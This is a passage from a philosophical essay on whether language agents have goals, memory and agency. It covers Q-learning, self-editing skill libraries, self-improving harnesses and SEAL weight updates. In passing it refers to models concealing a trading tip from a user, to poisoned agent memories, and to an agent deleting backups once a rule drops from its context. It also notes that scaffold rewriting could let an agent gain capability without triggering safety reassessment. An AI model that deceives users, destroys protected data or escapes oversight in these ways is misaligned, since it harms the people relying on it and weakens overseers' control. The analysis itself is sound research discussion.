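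Step 4 is harder to defend. Keshet bases it partly on how models learn to predict text, and writes that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own sampled attempts. Keshet also contrasts statistical correlations with responsiveness to reasons, but both may be descriptions of the same system at different levels, just as we can describe a brain by its firing rates without mentioning reasons. To find out whether a system responds to reasons, we have to change the reasons and see what it does. On that test, Shkolnikov's models did passably with Amy's knowledge and badly with Alpha's gains.

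Ownership is harder to test. Keshet observes that a model may say in one conversation that people should keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. A runtime could store the first statement and show it to the model later, and the model could then admit the inconsistency and change its answer. But Keshet holds that no functional organisation is enough to make an output a commitment. If so, it is hard to see what experiment could show that a machine had a commitment.

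Failing this test doesn't rule out agency in a weaker sense. For example, we think of scratching the sofa as something a cat does, even though we don't hold the cat morally responsible for it.

### Goals from training

Training can also be a reason to attribute goals to a system. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Some state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and learning connects that state to pecking because of this correlation. For Dretske, this is enough to make the pecking an action.

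Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets this condition. It learned to output "panda" because some pattern of its internal activity correlated with pictures of pandas. Yet AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but doesn't pursue a goal. Its output doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing now to make another possible later.

A reinforcement learner can. In one common method, called Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it corrects the estimate in proportion to

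R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose a simple trader can buy a share for a fee of 1 and then sell it for a profit of 10. Both estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each correction is made in full. The first time the trader buys, it learns only about the fee, so its estimate for buying falls to −1. When it sells, its estimate for selling rises to 10. If it tries buying again, the correction is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − (−1) = 9, which raises the estimate for buying to 8. The trader now has a tendency to buy because of what buying leads to, even though buying itself always costs money.

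Butlin counts a system as an agent if its outputs result from learning that takes account of how outputs affect later inputs and that promotes reward over a whole sequence of steps. Such a system remains an agent after its weights are frozen, because that learning still explains what it does. Many such systems would not count as agents under Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test. A model trained only to predict text is not an agent on Butlin's account, since its predictions during training don't affect what text it sees next.

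Butlin was writing before today's reasoning models, but they seem to meet the condition. Their training can reward a whole chain of reasoning or tool calls, in which each token changes the model's later inputs. So in Butlin's view training gives the model a goal, whereas Shkolnikov saw training as a reason to doubt that the goal belonged to the model.

Butlin's position in this disagreement is stronger. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) notes that psychologists and neuroscientists mostly regard humans and other animals as reinforcement learners too. If a bird can get goals by learning from reward, we can't deny that a program has goals just because it learned the same way. But even if training gave Gemma or Qwen goals, it doesn't follow that either model conceals the tip to achieve them. We would have to know whether training rewarded concealment, and we can't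 learn that from prompts alone.

This account is weakest in its treatment of copies. Butlin says that a system trained by imitation to behave just like a reinforcement learner would not be an agent. If the two had identical weights, every intervention on one would have the same effect on the other, so they would differ only in their past. Butlin similarly accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. But the distinction between the two trained systems would be of little use to someone deciding whether to let either manage money.

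### Agency in degrees

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, tries to avoid this dependence on origin. An account of agency should leave room for agents that evolution produced and agents that people designed, and Dung thinks it should also describe how they differ. There are five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness:** the system seeks out certain states across many situations, so that attributing goals to it helps to predict what it does.
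- **Autonomy:** it can start acting without someone else's prompting, and relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
- **Efficacy:** it can affect the world without a person carrying out its suggestions.
- **Planning:** it can do one thing for the sake of another, over longer or shorter periods.
- **Intentionality:** it has beliefs and can act for reasons.

A system can score high on one and low on another. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, has little efficacy but is still an agent. In Shkolnikov's experiment, Alpha has no efficacy, because the model only answers a question about a purchase that the experimenter wrote into the log. Its goal-directedness is also uncertain. If its goal were to maximise returns, we would expect the models to be more honest when concealment is costly, but they weren't. A tendency to hide things from people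 who don't know them predicts the results better, at least for some wordings.

Dung is stricter than Butlin about acting for reasons. Butlin suggests in the later paper that a reinforcement learner can act for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to look ahead. Dung regards looking ahead as a form of goal-directedness, and thinks acting for reasons may also require the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them. On Dung's account, neither looking ahead nor this kind of reflection has to involve consciousness.

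With a scale like this, we can say that a language agent has more agency than a pocket calculator and less than a cat in some respects, without first deciding where agency begins. But Amy can't tell from a profile of five scores whether Alpha deceived her or merely produced a false sentence.

### Turning Alpha into a working trader

Suppose a developer now gives Alpha a brokerage account and lets it place orders. Alpha then has efficacy. A timer that starts it every morning gives it a minimal kind of autonomy, which a television with a timer also has. If the runtime also keeps Alpha's notes from day to day and lets it write its own tools for analysing companies, Alpha could begin to form new goals from its experience, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require.

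None of this would satisfy Butlin if the model had only learned to predict text, because tools and free time don't provide the right history of learning. Reinforcement learning on long runs of simulated trading would provide that history. A brokerage account would not make Alpha able to own a commitment in Keshet's sense, even if its notes recorded its promises faithfully.

The hardest condition to meet is Barandiaran and Almendros's requirement that the system sustain itself. The developer could make Alpha pay for its own computing and shut it down when the money ran out, so that its continued operation depended on its trades. But people would still build and repair its computers, and after a bankruptcy its weights would remain unchanged on a disk, so someone could restart it, whereas no one can restart a bacterium that has starved.

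## An agent that rewrites its notes and code around a frozen model

A developer who restarted the bankrupt Alpha from its weights alone would get the same model without its notes. If Alpha had written down that one company always reports bad results in March, the restarted agent would have to lose money to learn that again. The note could affect Alpha's trades as long as the runtime kept it, even though no weights had changed.

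*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, argues that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability come from moving knowledge and procedures out of the model and into memory, written skills and the runtime. Engineers used to do most of that work, but some agents now do it themselves.

### Reading, acting and writing

*Memento-Skills* (2026) presents an agent that keeps a library of skills. Each skill is a folder containing a description of what the skill is for, along with prompts and code. The agent learns from a task in four steps:

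1. A small search model, called the router, picks the skill that seems most likely to work. If nothing fits, the agent can write a new skill.
2. The frozen model follows the skill and produces an answer.
3. A judge compares this with the correct answer, and the runtime updates the skill's success rate.
4. After a failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt, decides which skill was most responsible and rewrites its files. If that skill has failed too often, the agent creates a new one instead. The runtime can also test a rewritten skill and undo the change if it fails.

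The agent's policy is

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

where the sum runs over every item c in the memory M. Here s is the current situation, μ is the probability that the router retrieves item c, and p is the probability that the frozen model takes action a after reading c.

Suppose an agent reads the dates on invoices, and one from a London firm says 03/04/2026. The memory holds two skills. Skill A says that the month comes first, and skill B says that the day does. The router picks A 80% of the time. The model answers "3 April", which is correct, with probability 0.1 after reading A and 0.9 after reading B. The agent's chance of getting the date right is

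0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

It gets the date wrong, and the rewritten skill A says to check which country the invoice comes from. After reading this version, the model answers "3 April" with probability 0.95. If the router chooses as before, the chance is now

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.94

The function p is the same in both calculations. It would have given 0.95 even before the mistake if someone had shown the model the new text. Only the memory changed, and it changed because of the consequences of an earlier answer. If we intervene on the judge so that it marks the wrong date as correct, skill A stays the same, and the agent will probably misread the next London invoice too. So the grade on one task causally affects the answer on another, even though the runtime has cleared the context in between.

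The fourth question was whether the rule for producing outputs has changed, and the answer depends on whether "the rule" means p or π. *Memento-Skills* also points out that a single fixed rule governs the whole system if we count the memory as part of the state. Like the redescription objection, this is true but doesn't remove the causal arrow from the grade to the later answer.

The experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash on GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks that need web browsing and other tools, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. The comparison system had the same loop but could not rewrite its skills or create new ones after failures.

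| Benchmark | Test questions | Score without skill rewriting | Score with skill rewriting | Skills at the end, starting from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 65 | 52.3% | 66.0% | 41 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 342 | 17.9% | 38.7% | 235 |

Scores on the training questions rose much higher, reaching 91.6% on GAIA, but the agent was retrying questions that the judge had already marked wrong, so the test scores are better evidence of learning. The gain on the GAIA test was only about nine questions, and the agent never used most of the skills it had improved in training because the questions had so little in common. The exam result is more convincing because its questions fall into eight subjects, and a skill refined on one biology question often helped with another.

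### Does the agent use what it wrote?

The formula also covers the case where the memory has no effect on the answer. If the model answered "3 April" with probability 0.26 regardless of what it had read, the sum would be 0.26 for any memory contents.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested for this by altering the memories of four existing systems, using 13 models in all. Some memories were raw records of earlier successes, and others were condensed lessons from past attempts. Performance fell sharply on most tasks when the researchers emptied the raw records or replaced them with irrelevant ones, but it usually changed little when they did the same to the lessons.

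The strangest result came from ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons. Removing the lessons made the agent worse at four kinds of web task, but replacing their words with irrelevant advice, or even strings of symbols, hardly hurt it. Larger models performed better overall but were also largely insensitive to the lessons' content. Zhao and colleagues attribute this insensitivity partly to vague lessons, partly to models favouring the immediate context over retrieved material, and partly to tasks that the model can do without help.

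An agent can therefore score higher after it starts keeping notes even if it hasn't learned what is in them. To find out whether it has, we have to change a note's content and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Memento-Skills may do better on such a test because its skills include code, which takes effect once the agent runs it. But its experiments compared rewritten skills with unrewritten ones, not corrupted ones, so they don't show whether it would.

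*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents a method that uses interventions to estimate whether each candidate memory improves the model's answer. The method keeps only memories with a positive and stable effect. On a benchmark built from long conversations, it had the best task score of the methods compared, and the agent never adopted a memory that the experimenters had poisoned.

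### Agents that edit their own code

In the equations for the server agent, nothing the agent did could change the runtime's rules. An agent that can edit its own runtime needs another equation:

New runtime rules = edit(Weights, Old runtime rules, Records of past runs)

The runtime's rules are now a mechanism variable, and the agent's own past behaviour is among its causes.

Computer scientists have wanted such a system for decades. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. In practice, nobody can prove that giving a coding agent another tool will help it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system began with one simple coding agent and repeated these steps 80 times:

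1. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The outer program tests the copy on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The improvements were ones an engineer might make, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt. A version in which the original agent made all the edits soon stopped improving much. A version that kept only the latest agent also did worse, because one bad edit held back everything after it.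 The best agent's ancestry included two drops in performance.

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, so the scores are dated, but a transfer test is still informative. The code that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% on SWE-bench, but o3-mini only from 23.0% to 33.0%. The new code helped even with weights it had not evolved with, but how much it helped depended on the weights.

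The term "self-improvement" somewhat overstates what happens in this process. The parent agent stays in the archive unchanged, so the process is closer to breeding than to learning. In the Polyglot experiment, Claude wrote the edits and a different model, o3-mini, did the exercises. The agents also had no control over the outer program that chose the parents.

Later systems have made more of the process editable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turned test logs into an instruction about what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put that procedure inside the code the agent could edit. The agents then added lasting memory and performance tracking to it. A procedure that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also produced better agents for a new task, grading mathematics. The models and tests stayed fixed, and the results do not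 establish that earlier improvements speed up later ones.

In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had the same frozen model do the tasks and edit the runtime, using the current version of that runtime for both. The runtime started as 49 lines of code. After five rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 had each gained about 5 points on tasks held back from the editing, which put them level with Codex and Claude Code, two runtimes built by professional engineers. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, gained 1.9 points, which could have been chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna made its own runtime worse. The successful models' gains were smaller than those of 2025, but there was also less to gain, since the 49-line runtime had left these models only about five points behind the professional runtimes.

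### Is there a ceiling?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers acknowledged that the underlying model limited the system. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue this formally in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. They compare the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop, where better tools let the same hands do more without making them more skilful.

The argument starts from arithmetic. Suppose we score an agent's work from 0 to 1 and it starts at 0.4. All its future gains together can't exceed 0.6. If it gained at least 0.05 in every round, it would run out of room after 12 rounds, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues then add two assumptions about an agent with frozen weights W:

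- Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of results the agent can reach.
- There is a value V*(W) that the agent can't exceed with any scaffold the model can construct.

Under these two assumptions, the agent levels off at or below V*(W), and only a change to the weights or the network's design can raise that limit. The paper reports a computer check of the algebra but states that both assumptions are unproved. The second assumption is also nearly the same as the conclusion.

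The meaning of "can construct" is also unclear. A model that samples its output gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any text. With unlimited attempts and a reliable test, even a weak model would eventually write the scaffold that a strong model would have written, so the ceiling would depend little on the weights. If we limit the attempts, as we must in practice, the ceiling depends on both the weights and the number of attempts. I think the claim is plausible in that weaker form.

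The evidence for levelling off is weaker than the argument for it. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku each had four rounds to fix 55 software problems. Sonnet's average gain over its previous best fell from 0.156 in the second round to 0.068 and then 0.029, and Haiku's fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and 0.033. But the agents were revising their answers, not their scaffolds. The averages also include problems already solved, which can't improve, and the problems still unsolved were the hardest. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed usually fell from one saved version to the next, but it fell similarly in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before such tools existed.

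Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out most of these problems themselves and propose a better experiment, which they did not run. It would keep the model fixed and give it increasingly capable scaffolds, ending with one that lets it write tools and keep them. The researchers would count how many tasks the agent solved at least once in many attempts. If that number didn't rise with better scaffolds, it would be evidence against the first assumption.

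In Xu's results, stronger models gained more from editing their own runtimes, as the ceiling argument would predict. But Luna's failure shows only that it edited badly. Xu notes that in earlier work, where a strong model usually did the editing, improved harnesses often helped weaker models more. A weak model may therefore be able to use a good harness even if it can't write one.

The practical advice in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* holds even if there is no ceiling. AI developers' safety frameworks mostly call for a new assessment after further training. An agent that rewrites its scaffold between assessments could become more capable without triggering a new one, so auditors should check for changes to the scaffold as well as the weights.

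### Stateless at the core

Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett doubt that any of this produces an agent in the normal sense. In *Position* (2025), they argue that we must be able to tell an agent from its surroundings and recognise it as the same agent later, within and across sessions, and that its descriptions and actions must be reasonably consistent. A language agent does poorly on all of these requirements because the model at its core retains nothing between calls, samples at random, reacts to small changes of wording and receives everything as text.

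Stored notes don't solve this, in their view, because "memory is just another form of context." Whatever chooses the notes determines what the agent appears to be. Two agents can also share a model and part of a memory, which makes it unclear whether they are really two.

Perrier and Bennett are right that the model is stateless, but a system can retain state even when one of its parts doesn't. A computer's adding circuit retains nothing from one sum to the next, yet the computer stores the total. Similarly, the invoice agent's rewritten skill stays on the disk when the model isn't running. Their stronger point is that the model may not follow what its memory contains, and the experiments on condensed lessons support this.

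Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, give a more precise version of the worry. They ask whether the pieces of an agent's identity, such as its role, its goal and the rules it must follow, are all present when it chooses an action. Suppose the server agent retrieves one note at a time:

| Step | Goal of freeing space in the context | Rule against touching backups in the context |
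|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes |

Each piece appears at least once in any two consecutive steps, so the agent scores 100% on the measure called weak persistence. It scores zero on strong persistence, which requires both pieces at the same step. If the engineer asks about the goal and then about the rule, the agent can retrieve the right note each time and answer perfectly, but still delete the backups at step 3.

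The same logic applies to the weather. If it was rainy and sunny at the same moment today, then it was rainy today and sunny today, but a day can have both rain and sun without having them at the same moment. Retrieving more notes can even make the problem worse, because a long passage may push a short rule out of the context.

The paper reports no measurements, so we don't know how common this is in working agents. It suggests simple remedies, such as a block of text that the runtime puts in every context, or a check that blocks an action until the relevant rule is present. Both work with a stateless model, so the gap is a fault in some runtimes and doesn't show that language agents can't have lasting commitments.

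Strong persistence of a whole identity would also be a harsh standard for people. A vegetarian needs to remember the commitment only when there is meat on the menu. The standard makes more sense for a particular rule and the actions it governs. For example, the rule about backups has to be present whenever the agent is about to delete something.

### Otto's notebook again

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers counted a written record as part of someone's mind only under certain conditions. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it, rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at the information, and automatically trusts what he finds there. They also considered requiring that he had consciously endorsed the information in the past, but were unsure whether to.

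*Memory in the Loop* (2026) applies these conditions to language agents. Speed largely determines whether a memory is constantly and easily available. Whether the agent consults and trusts it depends on how the runtime connects it to the model. Many agents have memory as an optional tool, and a model that doesn't call the tool is like Otto leaving his notebook in a drawer. Memento-Skills does better because its router searches the library on every task. It is less clear that agents trust what they retrieve. Otto acts on the address in his notebook, but the ReasoningBank agent behaved much the same even when the lessons in front of it were nonsense.

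*The Library Theorem* (2026) argues that a model with an indexed store of files is a different cognitive system from the model alone, because the combination can search far more efficiently than either part could. Its conclusion depends on a similar condition, that the model actually uses the index. If the model answers from its training instead, the system is just the model again.

The philosopher Brie Gertler splits the extended-mind argument into two claims. The first is that mental processing can extend outside the head, as when someone always uses the same calculator. The second, which is more contentious, is that beliefs can too, such as Otto's belief about an address. A skill's code fits the first claim fairly well, because it does work that the model would otherwise have to do. A stored sentence such as "this firm writes the day first" would count as part of the agent's mind only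 if the second claim were true.

Even if the memory passes every test, Otto's case can't show that a frozen model with a folder of notes has beliefs, because Otto already had a mind for the notebook to extend. Someone who thinks the model has no beliefs can accept the argument about Otto and still deny that the agent has any.

### Beliefs in a file

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini try to fill that gap without first showing that the model itself has a mind. Their main example is the residents of Smallville, each of whom has a file, called a memory stream, that holds observations, plans and goals. In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), they argue that a stored sentence counts as a belief, a desire or a plan because of the role the architecture gives it. In their view, the model helps with the reasoning, but the beliefs belong to the whole agent.

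In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether language agents have beliefs and desires under several theories. For Jerry Fodor, beliefs and desires are inner states that have meaning, cause behaviour and roughly obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents clearly have such states, and that their language of thought is English. Theories that define belief by its everyday role give a similar answer, but those that define it by the role cognitive science discovers in humans may not, because the inner workings of language agents are so different. Even so, they conclude that a wide range of accounts allow language agents to have beliefs and desires.

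This is a good answer to the claim that memory is only more context. The sentences "Isabella wants to hold a party" and "Isabella was told about a party" both reach the model as text. If the first leads her to send invitations and the second only leads her to answer questions about the party, they have different roles, and on these theories that difference makes the first a desire and the second a belief.

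But assigning a sentence a role in the architecture doesn't guarantee that the model will use it that way. A developer can label a file "desires" and find that the model ignores it, as models often ignored condensed lessons. To check, we could replace Isabella's wish for a party with a wish for a quiet evening and leave the rest of her memories alone. The sentence was working as a desire if she stops inviting people and starts declining invitations, but not if she carries on as before.

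Suppose the stored sentences do play the roles of beliefs and desires, and the developer moves Isabella's memory stream to a different model. She would keep her stored wish to hold a party and her friends' names, but she might plan differently or misunderstand her own notes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view implies that many of her beliefs and desires could survive the move. Perrier and Bennett could reply that the move shows how little there was to identify as Isabella. The disagreement is partly about how much of an agent has to stay the same, a question people also raise about someone who has had a brain injury.

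But what the agent has learned is unusually easy to remove. Ren and colleagues note that changes to a scaffold are generally faster and easier to reverse than changes to a model. If someone restores the old version of skill A, the invoice agent immediately starts misreading dates from London again.

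## A model that updates its own weights

If the invoice agent's lesson had gone into the model's weights, undoing it would require restoring an earlier copy of the weights rather than one old file. That would also remove everything else the model had learned since that copy was saved.

Developers change a model's weights whenever they train it, but the model's own output much less often determines how those weights change. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a system in which it does.

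### How SEAL works

Students often prepare for an exam by rewriting the lecture material as notes and learning from those. SEAL does something similar. The model writes its own study material, called a self-edit, and a program then trains the model on it. When the task is to learn facts from a passage, the procedure is:

1. The model reads the passage and writes several alternative self-edits, each a list of things the passage implies.
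2. For each self-edit, the program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model. It uses a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies the original weights cheaply.
3. Each updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The self-edit that produced the largest improvement earns a reward.
5. The program discards the updated copies and trains the original model to write more self-edits like the rewarded one.

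For a frozen model, the equation for the weights was Weights(t+1) = Weights(t). SEAL has two equations instead:

- Updated copy = finetune(Weights, Self-edit)
- New weights = reinforce(Weights, Self-edit, Reward)

We can test each by intervening. Suppose a passage gives the year a bridge opened, and the model leaves the year out of its self-edit. If we add the year, the updated copy is more likely to give the right year later, when neither the passage nor the self-edit is in its context. If we swap the rewards of a good self-edit and a bad one, the model learns to write worse self-edits. So the answer to the fourth question is yes even if the system is the model alone and we don't count a notes file as part of the rule.

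Fine-tuning changes the weights to fit the self-edit the model wrote, whether or not it was useful, and only the reinforcement step takes account of how well the self-edit worked. After reinforcement learning ends, the model can keep writing self-edits and training on them, but nothing checks the results, so a false implication would go into the weights along with the true ones.

The reward for a self-edit also depends on the model's current weights. A self-edit that teaches one version of the model a fact may do nothing for a later version that already knows it. Zweiger and colleagues therefore calculated every reward using the current version. The weights are part of the situation in which the model acts, although it can't read them.

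### What SEAL gained and what it forgot

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. After two rounds of reinforcement learning on 50 passages each, the model answered questions about new passages that were no longer in its context. In one test, it updated its weights on a single passage at a time. In the other, it updated them on 200 passages together and then answered all 974 questions about those passages.

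| What the model trained on | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, without reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. Training on the model's own notes helped more, and teaching it to write better notes added another 7.3 points for single passages and 2.8 for the larger set. SEAL's notes also worked slightly better than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, perhaps because SEAL had been trained to write notes that this particular model could learn from.

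A second experiment used grid puzzles from an early version of ARC and an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. The self-edit was a choice of training settings, such as whether to add rotated copies of the examples, how fast to learn and for how long. The model wrote five self-edits for each of eight test puzzles. Of the 40 attempts, 29 led to a correct answer, compared with 8 before reinforcement learning. When the model saw the examples only in its prompt, it solved none of the puzzles.

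The researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve after the right fine-tuning, and a human-designed configuration solved all eight. So the experiment shows that the model learned to choose good settings for its own training, but not that SEAL can solve hard puzzles.

SEAL also forgets earlier passages as it learns new ones. When Zweiger and colleagues trained it on one passage after another and retested it on all the earlier ones, its scores on those fell gradually but did not collapse. SEAL's training had not rewarded retention, so a reward that penalised forgetting might help. A library of skills doesn't have quite this problem, because adding a file leaves the text of the other files unchanged. In a network, the same weights store many lessons, so a new lesson can damage an old one. The sharing also lets a lesson improve replies to prompts that never mention it.

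In SEAL, the model has very little control over how its training works. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a self-edit could in principle be any program for changing the system, including its scaffold. In practice, both SEAL and this follow-up let the model supply only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure turns into new weights.

### Weight updates in deployed models

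There is little public evidence that deployed models update their weights during use. In January 2026, Hoel treated deployed language models as static, and continual learning as a goal researchers were still pursuing. Ren and colleagues reported in July that self-improving agents were moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. But they count agents that change only their prompts, memory or tools as self-improving, so their report doesn't show how many change their weights.

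Computing time is one obstacle to self-updating. SEAL took about 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate each self-edit because it had to fine-tune and test a model, whereas many other rewards need only a single forward pass or a simple text comparison. Another obstacle is that one set of weights usually serves many people, so an update from one user's conversation would affect everyone else's replies unless each user had a separate adapter.

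Retraining during use could bring a large benefit if Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues are right about the ceiling on agents with frozen weights, because it could raise that ceiling.

### Asking the same question twice

Hoel, writing about consciousness, argues that people differ from language models because people keep learning. His argument includes an exact definition of a static system. He writes f for a system's input-output function and Δf for the change that learning makes to it. A system is static, with Δf = 0, if the same input can't produce different outputs at different times, not counting differences due to randomness or to internal changes that no input caused.

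SEAL's reading experiment can distinguish a system that learns from a static one. The system answers a question, studies the relevant passage, and answers again after its context is cleared. SEAL's average accuracy rose from 32.7% to 47.0%. A static system that receives only the question has the same chance of answering correctly both times, so it could match either result but not both.

There are two ways to try to make the static substitute work. One is to send it the whole history with each question, as with the lookup table. Hoel says a chatbot's context window works this way, and he regards it as external memory rather than learning. People don't need to hear an entire conversation again before adding a remark. The other is to replace the learner with a series of static snapshots, one for each stage of its learning. But someone would have to keep watching the original learner to know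 what the next snapshot should be, so we couldn't test the series on its own.

The reply about context windows depends on what we count as the system. If the system is the model alone, the history is part of its input, and the model is static. If the system includes the runtime, the input is only the user's latest message, and the history is stored inside the system. The same message can then get a different reply because earlier messages changed the stored history, so the chatbot is not static by Hoel's definition. People also store their conversations, though not word for word. His argument shows that a frozen model doesn't learn, but a system made of that model and a runtime that keeps its history can still learn.

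SEAL probably wouldn't satisfy Hoel either. He argues that if learning protects a theory of consciousness from his dilemma, the system must be learning whenever the theory says it is conscious, because a static system could replace it during any gap. SEAL's weights change only while the fine-tuning program runs and, like any other model's, are fixed when it answers a question. Hoel thinks every experience may leave a trace in people, and cites evidence that some brain cells can come to represent a place after a single trial. He leaves open whether language models might be conscious during training.

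Requiring constant learning for intelligence would be too strict. A doctor who makes a difficult diagnosis from what she already knows is using her intelligence, even if she learns nothing from the case.

### Unfolding a network that changes

The unfolding argument replaces a recurrent network with a feedforward one that gives the same outputs. *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* (O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues, 2025) offers proofs that a static feedforward network can't be functionally equivalent to a recurrent network with rapid plasticity, meaning one whose connections change quickly while it runs.

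For example, suppose a connection multiplies its input by a number w, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 after every input. If the input is 1 three times, the outputs are 1, 2 and 3. A static network that receives one input at a time must give the same output all three times. It can produce 1, 2 and 3 if it receives the whole sequence, but then it needs more inputs for every extra step.

Hoel notes that many of the proofs depend on limited resources. They don't rule out an infinitely large static system that contains every possible history. For a run of fixed length, a finite static network should be enough. We can unfold the plastic network into a row of copies, as before, if each copy passes on its current connection strengths along with its activity. In the example, each copy would pass on the current value of w.

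So a static substitute that sees only the present input can't match the behavior of a plastic system. Other substitutes could in principle, but they would have to be much larger. This limits the unfolding argument, but it doesn't show that consciousness requires plasticity. The limit also applies less clearly to SEAL, whose weights stay fixed while it processes a passage.

### Dretske on why a state causes what it does

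Dretske, whose account of action Butlin started from, gave a reason for caring about learning, and that reason doesn't depend on consciousness. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he asked how the meaning of an internal state could affect what the state does. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the words she is singing mean something, but the glass would have shattered even if they hadn't. If neurons move our muscles in the same way, what we believe might be equally irrelevant to what we do.

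Dretske answers that a state of the bird's visual system triggers a particular peck, but that we must also explain why this state causes pecking rather than something else. Part of that explanation is what the state indicated while the bird was learning to peck at red pellets. A thermostat's metal strip also controls the heater because it indicates the temperature, but only because an engineer knew this and wired the strip to the heater.

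SEAL's reinforcement learning could work much as the bird's learning does. For example, an internal state of the model might respond to dates in a passage. If notes that list dates separately lead to more correct answers, training may connect this state to listing them. The state would then cause the model to list dates because it indicates that the passage contains them. The researchers defined SEAL's reward, but this doesn't distinguish the two cases, since an experimenter also supplies the bird's pellets.

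However, this doesn't separate SEAL from a frozen model, because Dretske's condition concerns how a state got its causal role, which may have happened entirely in the past. A man who can no longer form new memories still takes an umbrella because he sees rain. A frozen model's internal states also came to influence its outputs during training because of what they correlated with.

I think past training meets Dretske's condition, at least for behaviour that the training shaped. One could object that training is more like the engineer's wiring than the bird's learning, since developers choose the data and the rewards. But developers don't look through the network for a state that indicates dates and then connect it to an output. The training algorithm makes the connection because of the correlation. Dretske also denied that evolution could take the place of learning, arguing that natural selection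 explains why there are animals with a certain wiring, but not how one individual came to be wired that way. Training does change an individual network, and developers later freeze that network's weights.

Updating the weights during use lets a model acquire new reasons and lose old ones. Suppose a model learned in training that a certain phrase indicated a genuine bank email, and fraudsters then start using it. In a frozen model, the internal state that detects the phrase still tends to produce trust, although text in the context can override this tendency. A model that trained on the results of its mistakes could lose the tendency altogether.

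Even so, as Butlin's example of AlexNet showed, meeting the condition is not enough for agency.

### From acting to training

A model can stop relying on the fraudsters' phrase only if the results of its mistakes reach its weights. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that this feedback is the main thing language models lack compared with living agents. They start from active inference, a theory in which organisms try to reduce the mismatch between what they expect to sense and what they do sense, by changing either their expectations or the world. Someone who expects a warm room and finds it cold can accept that it is cold or close the window.

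They argue that language models already act on the world in this sense. Websites publish the models' text, people carry out their plans, other programs use their output, and readers pick up ideas from them. But in 2023 developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year, and most of the consequences of the previous models' actions never entered the training data.

A model can see some results of its actions in its context, and reinforcement learning before release lets actions affect the weights. Neither gives the actions of a deployed model an effect on later training. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways for that to happen, from the loosest connection to the tightest:

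1. The model's text appears on the internet, and developers train the next model on it.
2. Developers use conversations with users to fine-tune later versions of the model.
3. The model's outputs and users' responses update its weights continuously.

The connection is tighter when the delay is shorter, when successive versions share more of their weights, and when interactions make up more of the training data.

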